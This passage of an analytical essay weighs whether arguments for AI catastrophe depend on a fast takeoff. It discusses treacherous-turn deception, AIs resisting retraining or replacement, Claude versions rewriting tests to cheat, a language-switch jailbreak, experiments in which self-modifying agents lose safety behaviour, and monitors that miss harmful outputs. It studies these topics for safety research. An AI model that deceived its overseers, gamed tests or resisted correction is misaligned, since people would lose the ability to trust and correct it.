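The argument applies in full if a single self-modifying agent drives the takeoff, but if many copies of an AI drive it, the argument also requires that their faults push them toward the same outcome and persist from one task to the next. Otherwise, a fast takeoff could still cause terrible accidents, some of which might be irreversible. But no AI would be using its lead to keep people from regaining control, so the claim that a failure must be permanent would need other support.

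The argument is weakest if AI services, rather than a single goal-directed agent, drive the takeoff. A project with the best services could still gain a decisive advantage, but it would pursue the goals of the people giving the orders. Drexler says that human organisations using such services would naturally pursue resources and power. He also expects misuse and economic disruption to arrive sooner than people think, and worries about systems that become so good at giving people what they appear to want that they undermine human judgement. These dangers are serious, but they are misuse and gradual erosion, which the argument is supposed to exclude.

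Drexler accepts that people could use advanced services to build a dangerous agent, but he argues that a well-prepared world would already have superintelligent security services able to contain it. Those services would have to spread before anyone built the agent. In a six-month takeoff inside one company, that company might be the only one with them, and everyone else would be relying on it to build the defences before a dangerous agent.

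## Whether the first attempt must succeed

If the leading project builds an agent with lasting goals, how dangerous it is depends on two more premises. The first, Misalignment by default, is that the agent's goals will probably differ from the ones its developers intended. The second, One attempt, is that nobody can correct the mistake once the AI is able to take over. People often defend both by pointing to a fast takeoff, but parts of each would be just as true if takeoff lasted twenty years.

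### Why an AI's goals might be wrong

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, and getting better at that gives a system no reason to want something else. A superintelligence could understand human ethics in detail, since it would need to predict what people do, and still not care about it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gives a reason to think that training could produce such a system. Training reliably produces an accurate picture of the world, because that helps with almost every task. It produces niceness less reliably, because an AI that merely predicts what a nice person would do can score just as well.

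The standard objection is that the thesis only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Under the thesis, a superintelligence could have excellent or terrible goals, and there is no way to tell from it which a developer will get.

Defenders therefore have to add a claim about how people build AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers grow modern AIs through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can write the intended goals in directly. Clara Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book for *Asterisk* magazine, answers that developers train these AIs on human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. She thinks the failures so far have had familiar motives. Chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps them coming back. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried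 to break up a journalist's marriage, behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend, and developers have since made such outbursts very rare. Collier adds that Yudkowsky already expected alien goals in 2006, when he thought programmers would write AIs by hand. (He was relying then on goals changing during self-improvement, which is a separate argument.)

Christiano compares training to animal breeding. He thinks that humans carefully bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour, though the method might fail at abilities far beyond ours. The comparison is speculative, but it illustrates the real disagreement between Collier and Yudkowsky, which is whether good behaviour in the range developers can test would continue outside it. Collier accepts that methods that worked on a chatbot from 2023 may not work on much more capable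 systems, and Yudkowsky doesn't deny that training can make today's models polite.

Nobody knows how hard the alignment problem is. Christiano says that society has put very little effort into it, so the failure of a few researchers to solve it is weak evidence that it can't be solved. The uncertainty about its difficulty makes misalignment a serious possibility, but the orthogonality thesis alone doesn't show that misalignment would happen by default.

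The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and remove threats, which would make a wrong goal dangerous and not just disappointing. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none if somebody switches it off. The same is true of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips or win at chess.

But an AI with a reason to seek power may still not seek it. The risk of failure may outweigh that reason, and an AI whose goal ends with its current task has little reason to seek power at all. Christiano sees a good chance that powerful AIs will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, but he thinks Yudkowsky's reasoning about these incentives is too sloppy to justify Yudkowsky's confidence. The thesis also doesn't settle how many people would die. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety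 organisation, points out in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025) that an AI only just able to take over might have to kill people to get their resources, while a far stronger one might not need to. A takeover without deaths could still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because humanity would have permanently lost control of its future.

### Why good behaviour might not be reassuring

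An AI with the wrong goals might behave well until it is too strong to stop and then attack, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Suppose it would get 60% of what it wants by cooperating, everything by taking over, and nothing if it tried to take over and failed. It would do best to cooperate until its chance of success passed 60%, and then attack. Its goals would be the same throughout, and developers who had watched it closely would have seen only good behaviour until then.

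Max Harms, an alignment researcher, describes a version without deception in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. A weak AI may never consider taking over, because such thoughts don't help it get anything. The first AI to plan seriously for a takeover could then be the first one able to carry it out. Harms doesn't claim this will happen, and he calls it a hard question whether the first dangerous AI will be much like earlier models.

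Neither version depends on how long the takeoff takes. The AI in the example changes its behaviour when its chance of success passes 60%, whether reaching that point took a day or a decade.

Christiano objects that an AI waiting to take over would have to conceal what it can do. Developers constantly adjust their models to produce impressive results, so training would favor a model that showed its full abilities over one that held back. Before any AI can design molecular machines, people will have seen AIs do something slightly less impressive. This is a strong argument against hidden abilities but a much weaker one against hidden goals, because an AI could do its best work on every task and still intend to take over later. Christiano accepts that, at some level of capability, a very wide range of motives would lead an AI to perform well in training.

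His other, better objection is that researchers can study deception in models too weak to do much harm, and if they learn to prevent it, they can go on to study whatever problems it was hiding. A treacherous turn also requires good judgement about when to act. As Adamczewski's earlier point implies, if progress is gradual, some AI will probably misjudge its chances and give itself away.

### One critical try and many earlier ones

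A "first critical try" need not be dangerous, because the phrase describes what would happen after a failure, not how likely failure is. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker could not learn from the mistake, but the drinker need not worry, because the water is almost certainly safe.

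Carlsmith says the first critical try in AI begins when AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. Until then, people are safe because AIs can't take over, but after that people are safe only if AIs choose not to. He distinguishes four ways AIs could gain this advantage.

| Who could disempower humanity | What would have to happen | Opportunity to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | It tries | None, if it can really win |
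| Several AIs able to coordinate | They all try together | None, if they can really win |
| Several AIs acting separately over a short period | Many seek power at about the same time | Little |
| Several AIs acting separately over a long period | Many seek power at different times | More, since people could deal with one before the next |

If an AI escapes from its developers, people may recover before a second escapes six months later, but probably not if the second follows within days. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over, which would prevent the first kind of critical try. He considers the second and third kinds harder to avoid, because people will probably rely on some powerful AIs to restrain others.

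Once an AI can take over and is willing to, people have only one attempt at alignment, almost by definition. How well they can prepare for it is an open question. Christiano says Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before it. "I agree with the former but disagree with the latter," he writes. Researchers can already build small models of alignment failures, work towards standards for understanding a model's internal workings, and make progress on unsolved questions of theory. Christiano thinks the critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions than for science. A company can build a profitable AI without solving alignment, so it may not have to face the problem until it is too late.

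Yudkowsky answered this kind of criticism in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). He says he never denied that people can learn from weaker AIs, and that the question is whether they can learn enough. Most of his evidence comes from engineering and war. In 1982, a software update meant to protect the battery of NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could never receive another correction. NASA lost a later probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months in zero gravity. NASA knew the relevant physics and had experience with earlier probes, but no test on the ground could have reproduced those eleven months. France learned a great deal from the First World War and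 built the Maginot Line, but in 1940 German forces came through the Ardennes faster than French planners had thought possible.

Yudkowsky argues that a test too safe to kill anyone differs from the real situation because it is safe. Researchers can experiment safely only on AIs that couldn't take over, and an AI that reasons well will know whether it could. He compares such tests to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

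These examples show that careful preparation can fail, but they don't show how often it does, because Yudkowsky chose them for their failures. Viking 1 had landed on Mars and worked there for six years before the bad update. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, which succeeded on the first try because engineers had practised in similar enough but less dangerous conditions. Yudkowsky reasonably replies that NASA understood space far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI. That difference makes the analogy more worrying but less useful for estimating how likely failure is.

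In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky said that none of the difficulties he listed would be impossible for human science to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries. His pessimism therefore depends on how much time and how many attempts people will have, as well as on how hard the problem is. A slower takeoff would give people more time, but it wouldn't let them retry the critical test.

In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks put the other view in terms of probabilities. At each level of AI capability, there is some chance of a catastrophe that nobody can undo. Preparatory work with weaker AIs can lower that chance, by an amount that depends on how long people have those AIs, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones. People face the danger again at each level until there is a catastrophe or they hand over to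 AIs that can manage the rest safely. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, concluded that the dispute is about how much of the preparatory work carries over from one level to the next, and that Yudkowsky's essay has no argument that could settle this. That seems right, because a story about a space probe can show that too little might carry over, but measuring how much does requires research on AI.

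### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die (quoted in McAleese, 2026, *IABIED Book Review*). They also say that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. Collier argues that this relies on an unstated assumption that today's AIs are so different from a superintelligence that studying them can't teach us anything. A sudden leap in capability would justify the assumption, but the book barely mentions a fast takeoff, let alone defends one. Collier writes that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people will have more than one shot.

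Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Harms takes the same position in his reply. He says most steps in the book's argument have nothing to do with speed, including the claims that AIs have goals nobody chose and that almost any goal makes power useful. In the book's takeover story, the AI can't improve itself much and doesn't become vastly superintelligent until well after humans have lost control.

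Harms compares aligning a powerful AI to deflecting an asteroid discovered so late that people have only one chance. Their experience with earlier spacecraft is relevant, but they still have only one chance. Gradual progress in AI would similarly let people practise on easier problems. If a weak AI tries to take over and fails, developers may learn something useful, but they still have no experience with an AI that would have succeeded. Harms agrees that a long period of practice would help, and wants policies to slow AI down partly for that reason.

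Collier replied in the comments, conceding that she had used "FOOM" too loosely. After several drafts that tried to distinguish it from other kinds of rapid progress, she had chosen the most extreme wording, which she now agreed was inaccurate. She still maintained that the book's argument depends on a radical discontinuity, mainly because its conclusion is so strong. She would accept that superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. But the book tries to show that every current plan will fail, and she thinks gradual progress gives one of them a real chance of working.

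Concluding that the first attempt will almost certainly fail requires much more pessimistic assumptions than concluding that it is very risky. Suppose ten conditions change between the last safe test and the first critical try, and a safety method has a 95% chance of surviving each change. If the chances are independent, the method has about a 60% chance of surviving all ten. If whatever gets it through one change also gets it through the others, its chance could be close to 95%. Either figure would mean an appalling risk, but neither is close to certain failure. The chance of success would fall to about 3% if the method had a 70% chance of surviving each change and those chances were independent. A sharp break in capability or profound ignorance of how AIs work would be a reason to assume such low figures.

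Collier also questioned whether every misaligned superintelligence could take over, since that depends on the world around it as well as on its intelligence. There may be a wide range of AIs that outperform human experts but still can't overpower everyone, especially if their plans rely on new biology. The biologists she consulted doubted that anyone could do such work without many slow experiments. People could still recover from mistakes made with these less powerful superhuman AIs. This is the best part of her case because it gives a reason to expect useful practice on systems much closer to one that could take over than today's models are.

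Much of the later argument concerned Sable, the AI in the book's story. Its developers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and in that time it works out how to escape their control. Collier described this as an AI waking up with a completely new ability and desire. A defender of the book answered that earlier models had already had the same ideas, and that Sable is only better at pursuing them. The story mentions that AI models were thinking about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024. Sable pursues such ideas better because of three technical improvements, and the defender thought that recent generations of real models had differed by about as much.

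Collier responded that if Sable is only a stronger version of earlier models, developers should be able to use what they learned from those models to contain it. The book's answer is that safeguards can fail after quite small changes. AI companies trained their chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users were still getting around the refusals by asking in Portuguese, which required no leap in the models' intelligence. That example seriously weakens the idea that continuous progress makes safety methods carry over smoothly. But people discovered this failure in a weak model and could then fix it, which is how Collier expects most of the learning to happen.

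As Harms argues, a gradual takeoff would still end in a test that people can't repeat, but Collier is right that this isn't enough to make failure nearly certain.

### Whether AIs could help align their successors

Some critics think the book skips the most important period, when AIs are about as capable as people or somewhat more so. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who expects this period to last months or years, citing estimates by Davidson and Houlden. He thinks this period would give researchers a much better idea of what the first superintelligence will be like, and vast amounts of AI labour to help with alignment. In his view, humans would align an AI slightly below human level, work with it to align the next one, and continue from there, so they would never have to align a strong superintelligence by themselves.

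Shlegeris makes a similar point by separating two versions of the book's thesis. He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. To drop those conditions, he says, Yudkowsky and Soares need to claim either that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, or that the world will have capable AIs and more experienced researchers by then but these differences won't help. The first claim depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, while the second would make speed unimportant. Shlegeris thinks they rely on the second and hardly defend it.

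How long the period would last is uncertain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, argues in *The Problem* that AI is unlikely to stay long at the level of the best human scientists, since giving it ten times the computing power can be as simple as connecting ten times as many chips. Collier points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, but that it has spent years there. Christiano thinks AI will probably take years to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition, with a real chance that it takes only months. He hopes that AIs able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment research.

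One commenter on Shlegeris's review compared this hope to going from alchemy to a successful first Moon landing in about three years, and called it only "moderately crazy". The commenter identifies a real weakness, since people who don't know what a solution looks like may not recognise one when an AI offers it, and a misaligned AI might offer a false one. Christiano replies that checking research is nearly always much easier than producing it. That is true of a mathematical proof, but less clearly true of an argument that an AI will stay loyal after it becomes able to take over, because the direct test of that argument is the critical try itself.

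A faster takeoff leaves less time for human review and slow experiments, though it doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of alignment research AIs do. If an AI must do a fixed amount of research to become superintelligent, and the company devotes an extra tenth of that amount to alignment, the amount of alignment work will be the same whether the takeoff lasts a year or a month. But suppose the AIs make 1,000 proposals for keeping the next model safe, and the staff can check five a day. They can check them all if the takeoff lasts at least 200 days, but in a 30-day takeoff they can check only 150 and have to trust the AIs about the rest. Companies could use other AIs to check the proposals, but copies of the same model may share the fault they are looking for.

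### What a fast takeoff adds

A fast takeoff gives people less chance to prepare for an AI takeover. How much this matters depends on how many problems show up in weaker models. A fast takeoff doesn't make an AI's goals wrong, at least for a given training method, and it doesn't make a successful takeover harder to reverse.

Suppose a training method has 20 faults, any of which could be fatal in an AI able to take over. With each new model, developers find and fix half of the remaining faults that are visible in weak models. A new model takes three months, as Forethought estimates. The table shows the average number of faults left at the first critical try.

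| Time to prepare | Models | All 20 faults visible early | 18 visible early | 10 visible early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| 6 months | 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 years | 8 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 10 |

If an AI has twenty potentially fatal faults and all are visible early, two years of work removes almost all of them, and a three-month takeoff would be far worse. If half are hidden until an AI can take over, the extra time helps much less, because those ten remain however long people wait. Christiano's expectations are closer to the first case and Yudkowsky's to the second. Takeoff speed therefore matters more to people who are optimistic about learning from weak models than to people who expect the worst problems to stay hidden.

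The table rests on the optimistic assumption that developers actually fix the problems they find. One participant in the discussion of *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* warns that training an AI not to scheme could instead teach it to hide its scheming better. Many apparent fixes might then leave the underlying problem in place.

Warnings are also less likely when takeoff is short, because there are fewer models that might get caught. If each model with bad goals has a 20% chance of trying to seize power too early and getting caught, the chance of a warning is 20% with one model, 36% with two and 83% with eight. People would still have to act on the warning. Harms says that developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, but none blatant enough to make most of them change course. In the book's story, even a cautious government achieves only a delay, which ends when someone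 more reckless runs a stolen copy of the AI.

Some failures do appear early. A commenter replying to Collier mentioned versions of Anthropic's model Claude that had rewritten tests to cheat at coding tasks. Developers can study such cheating and respond to it because these models are nowhere near able to take over. This is the kind of learning Christiano expects.

But this kind of cheating is fairly easy to discover, because anyone who reads the altered tests can see it. An AI preparing for a treacherous turn would behave well whenever it suspected that developers were watching. The cheating is therefore good evidence that some bad behaviour shows up in weaker models, but almost no evidence about whether hidden long-term goals would show up too.

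## Whether repeated self-improvement changes an AI's goals

The faults discussed so far come from ordinary training, and a fast takeoff matters mainly because it gives developers less time to find them. Repeated self-improvement could also cause misalignment directly, by changing goals that were right to begin with. Researchers call this value drift, and Yudkowsky's early case for expecting alien goals relied on it. Collier objects that if an intelligence explosion warps an AI's values anyway, how developers train today's models hardly matters. This is a fair criticism of a book that spends a chapter on training methods, but it doesn't show that an AI's goals would survive an intelligence explosion.

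### Three ways for goals to change

An AI could rewrite itself by changing its own code, instructions, memory or parameters. The danger is that a change that makes the AI better at some task could also alter its goals as a side effect.

An AI could instead train a successor. The successor would get its goals from its own training, so the older AI would face the same alignment problem that human developers face now.

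The third possibility is that goals shift as an AI comes to understand more, even if nobody edits them. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of a system whose goal concerns the amount of diamond in the world, where diamond is defined as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the system adopts a model of the world based on quantum physics, it has to work out what counts as an atom in the new model, and so what counts as diamond. A goal such as human wellbeing leaves much more room than diamond does for a new interpretation that the developers would reject.

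A fast takeoff would involve many rewrites and successors in a short time. An AI's goals could also shift because its understanding improves, which requires no rewrites or successors and could happen in a single model after years of slow progress.

### Why wanting to keep a goal may not be enough

The classic reply is that an agent has good reason to prevent changes to its goals. For example, an AI whose goal is to prove theorems would refuse a change that made it pursue paperclips instead, because it would judge the change by its present goal and expect few new theorems to result. Soares and Fallenstein think agents would have this incentive by default, even if their preferences conflicted with what their programmers intended. Goal preservation therefore helps people only if the goals are already right, and otherwise makes the error harder to correct.

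An AI could want to keep its goals and still not know how. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, imagines a paperclip-making AI that builds a more capable AI to collect steel, and realizes its mistake when the new AI starts dismantling the first AI's hardware. Copying the first AI's goal into the new one might not help. If the goal credits each AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two would compete for the same metal, and the new AI would be the stronger competitor.

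Salib concludes that an AI might decline to improve itself, depending on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning the result. An AI that can improve itself will go ahead if it doesn't see the danger, but will wait if it does and can't yet align a successor. Salib thinks waiting is more likely, because people can already see the danger and still find alignment hard. He predicts that progress will pause near human level if AIs get to decide.

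AIs that don't want to be replaced may not be able to prevent it. In late 2026 people still decided when to train a new model, and companies were training new ones as quickly as they could. Salib's argument also applies only to AIs with lasting goals of their own. If such an AI had to help train its replacement, it would have a reason to pass on its own goals instead of the ones its developers asked for.

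### The tiling-agents problem

Testing a successor always leaves some chance of error, and that chance would grow over a long series of successors. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore looked for agents that could prove their successors safe. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), they modelled agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest version runs into a problem in mathematical logic.

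Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system *T*, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's future actions, because if it could predict them all, the successor wouldn't be more intelligent. It has to prove instead that every action *T* proves safe really is safe.

A consistent agent that reasons in a formal system *T* can't give its successor blanket approval to take any action that *T* proves safe. To do so, the agent would have to prove that whenever *T* proves an action is safe, the action is safe. Löb's theorem holds that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true", then *T* also proves *X*. If *X* is "this action is safe", the agent could then prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

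The first agent can get around the obstacle by using a stronger system that includes the assumption that *T* is sound. It can then approve a successor that uses *T*. But that successor can approve only an agent that uses a still weaker system. Each step loses one level of strength, so a chain of fifty successors would need to start with fifty levels.

Other approaches change the way the agent reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketches proofs that certain agents would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. One assumption is that an agent's success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. Another is that its separate decisions don't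 work against one another, though Demski and colleagues think the proof relies too heavily on this assumption. The results concern only whether an agent would want to change its goals, so a programming mistake could still change them by accident.

The obstacle is less worrying for present-day AI than it may sound, because Löb's theorem rules out one very strong guarantee but is no reason to think that goals will actually change. Companies don't ask for a proof before they train a new model, and an agent can have good evidence that its successor is safe without being certain. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes approximate trust over a limited period instead of full certification.

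*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that every kind of automatic check has a limit. Moser and colleagues consider a gate that examines each proposed update and always either accepts or rejects it. A system that knows how the gate works could propose a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected, so the gate is wrong either way. Therefore no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate that makes random choices can't do this reliably.

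The theorem doesn't rule out safe self-improvement, since a gate that rejected every update would never let a bad one through. But it means a careful project must sometimes reject real improvements, which is a disadvantage in a race. A project can regain its guarantees by testing a finite list of updates for a limited time, but the guarantees then cover only what the tests measure. Moser and colleagues show that each update in a series can raise the tested score while lowering true performance. This could happen if each version were tested for only an hour, and each update improved behaviour in the first hour but made it worse afterwards.

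### Soares's claim that abilities generalise further

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that an AI's goals are likely to go wrong as it becomes more capable, whether or not it modifies itself. He thinks an AI will at some point become capable in situations far outside its training, as humans did when they went from gathering food to building rockets. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and expects the AI's good behaviour not to carry over to those situations.

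His main example is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. They knew nothing about genetics, but hunger and sexual desire led them to survive and reproduce. When people later learned what evolution had selected them for, they didn't adopt it as their goal. They still had the same desires, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without conceiving.

Soares argues that very different problems reward the same habits of accurate thinking because they share an underlying logic, so an AI that improves in one area is likely to improve in others. He argues that nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its developers want. Some trained behaviour, such as allowing people to shut the AI down, also interferes with almost any goal, so an AI that reasons better has more reason to abandon that behaviour.

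Evolution is only one example, and nothing corrected humans after they invented condoms, whereas developers can watch a model's behaviour and retrain it. Soares accepts that people who foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection did, though he thinks current proposals aren't good enough. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI and how much it acts on its own. Speed therefore matters to Soares's claim. The same gain in ability may reveal the same bad goals at any speed, but developers can supervise a model much less closely if the gain takes only a week.

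### How small risks add up

Suppose an AI's goals have a 99% chance of surviving each self-modification or replacement by a successor. If the chances are independent, the goals have about a 90% chance of surviving ten such changes (0.99^10) and about a 61% chance of surviving fifty (0.99^50).

The result depends heavily on the assumptions behind it.

| Assumption | Goals survive 10 handovers | Goals survive 50 handovers |
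|---|---|---|
| Independent 1% risk at each handover | 90% | 61% |
| The same, but checks find and repair nine faults in ten | 99% | 95% |
| 1% chance of one shared fault that ruins the first handover, otherwise no risk | 99% | 99% |
| Risk starts at 1% and doubles after every ten handovers | 90% | 4% |
| Risk starts at 1% and halves after every ten handovers | 90% | 82% |

The overall chance of success is higher when any fault would be shared, because a method that works once keeps working. But if the fault is there, every later AI inherits it, and AIs that check one another may all miss it. The last two rows matter most for a takeoff. The risk would grow if more capable AIs were harder to align, and it would shrink if AIs got better at alignment faster than the problem got harder. Nobody has measured the risk at even one handover, so the 99% is only an illustration. All the figures assume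 that the first AI had the right goals. If the chance of that were only 80%, the 61% in the first row would fall to 48%.

A fast takeoff makes value drift worse because people can inspect fewer of the handovers. Suppose a takeoff involves fifty handovers, each with a 1% chance of changing the AI's goals, and a two-week human inspection cuts that chance to 0.1%. In a two-year takeoff, people can inspect all fifty, and the original goals have a 95% chance of surviving. In a six-month takeoff, they can inspect only 13, and the chance of survival falls to 68%. In a ten-day takeoff, they can't inspect any, and it falls to 61%. People could instead inspect only the latest model, which might also reveal older faults, but by then a model with the wrong goals might be better at hiding them.

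Fifty handovers in six months couldn't all involve training a new leading model, though. If each training run took three months, there would be time for only two. If each run had a 99% chance of preserving the goals, the chance that they survived both would be about 98%. Training a new model is presumably riskier than changing a few instructions, so 99% may be too high for it. Most of the fifty handovers would have to be quick changes to an existing model's memory, tools or instructions, or short periods of extra training. Researchers have begun to test these kinds of changes.

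### Experiments on drift

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had AI agents manage a simulated investment fund. They gave each agent a goal, such as maximising profit, then sent it emails and news articles that favoured a conflicting goal, such as cutting emissions, but never directly ordered it to switch. On a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (the most possible), four models with a plainly worded profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93. More forceful instructions greatly reduced drift. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

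*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading. The newer models then took over from an older one, GPT-4o-mini, which had already drifted for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal within ten rounds.

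In a harder version, the agents had to cut emissions for a time before going back to pursuing profit, and only GPT-5.1 consistently switched back after the longer emissions phase. The other models often invested new money correctly but failed to sell the shares they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, though it could also be carelessness about a predecessor's unfinished work.

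This experiment comes closest to a faulty handover, because a more capable model adopts a weaker one's mistake. But the weaker model passed on only a record of its actions and didn't train its successor, and the correct goal remained in the successor's instructions throughout. GPT-5.1's results suggest that models can learn to resist this kind of drift.

Other experiments let the AI change itself. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on coding problems the models had set themselves. Tests of their responses to harmful requests, run every ten training steps for 200 steps, showed a gradual decline in safety. In a separate test, a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, kept the same parameters but spent three rounds writing down strategies from its past coding work. With those notes available, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from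 99.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested three more recent models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, as personal assistants. Each assistant first worked through ordinary tasks and could update its instructions, memory or tools as it went. The researchers then switched off further updates and compared it with a copy that had never changed. The updated assistants completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. However, they behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while the copies never did. One assistant had written itself a tool that removed private information only on request, instead of by default.

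The zero for the unchanged copies is misleading, because Das and colleagues searched for tests that the copies would pass and the updated assistants would fail. The results for every test they tried are more informative, and they show a real but much smaller difference. The updated assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the unchanged copies failed 833 (24%).

Ability rose while safety fell in these results, as Soares would predict, but a simpler explanation is that the agents kept changes that helped with their tasks and nothing in the process rewarded them for staying safe. They mostly lost cautious habits, such as refusing harmful requests or asking permission. None of the experiments involved an AI that replaced one lasting goal for the world with another, or followed a long line of AIs that trained one another. The experiments are good evidence that unchecked self-modification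 can wear away safety training, but weak evidence about what would happen to a superintelligence's goals.

### Whether AIs could check their successors

Human inspection is slow, but AIs could do much of the checking, as MacAskill hopes. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* imagines 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, working at ten times human speed, who would do about 50,000 years of research in a six-month takeoff. They could run many more tests on each successor than people could, and if they had the right goals, they would want the successor to share them. The essay accepts that their task would be harder than ours in one respect, because they would have to align a superintelligence, while people need to align only an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves.

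People would themselves have to align only AIs of intermediate ability. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the motives of such AIs can be imperfect, because nobody has to be happy with the result of pursuing them to an extreme. That standard is much easier to meet than getting a superintelligence's goals exactly right.

Soares and Fallenstein doubt that people can safely delegate alignment work to an AI. An AI asked to improve computer vision has little reason to cheat, since better vision would help it with most goals. An AI with the wrong goals does have a reason to cheat when asked to design a successor that accepts correction.

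In a small test of one AI checking another, Das and colleagues built a monitor that read Kimi K2.5's written reasoning and used GPT 5.6 Sol to verify anything suspicious. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (71%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. If checks caught and repaired the same share of faults at every handover in the first row of the table, the chance of preserving the goals through fifty handovers would rise from 61% to about 86%. But the monitor caught only 55% of harmful outputs when the assistant had changed its tools, because the reasoning could look harmless while the fault was in the tool. Checking a successor's goals would probably be harder still.

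AIs that check their successors could keep pace with a fast takeoff, so speed would matter much less if the first checker were trustworthy and competent. But if it had the wrong goals, it could approve successors that shared them, and a fast takeoff would leave people little time to discover that the checks had failed.

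## Whether a short transition leaves no time for other risks

A fast takeoff leaves people little time to notice that an AI's goals have gone wrong, but also little time to start a war, release a pathogen or drift into dependence on AI. Defenders of the argument can use the second point to support Exclusion, the premise that other causes are unlikely to produce a comparable catastrophe. This support depends on the other dangers growing with time rather than with something else.

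### Step risk and state risk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk*, a state risk comes from being in a particular state, and a step risk comes from moving to a new one. Asteroids are a state risk. If nobody can deflect them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because it has an extra year to do so. The entry's clearest example of a step risk is AI. The danger starts with the transition and doesn't generally depend on how long the transition lasts.

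Suppose a state risk has a constant hazard of λ a year, and people live with it for *T* years. To survive the whole period they have to survive every moment of it, and multiplying those chances together gives *e*^(−λ*T*). The chance of a catastrophe is therefore

1 − *e*^(−λ*T*).

Suppose misalignment carries a 20% risk of catastrophe however long the takeoff lasts, while the other risks together carry a hazard of 1% a year. Over a ten-year takeoff, the other risks add up to a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, and misalignment accounts for about two-thirds of the danger. Over a five-week takeoff, the other risks add up to about 0.1%, and misalignment accounts for more than 99%. Misalignment's share rises only because the other risks have less time to occur.

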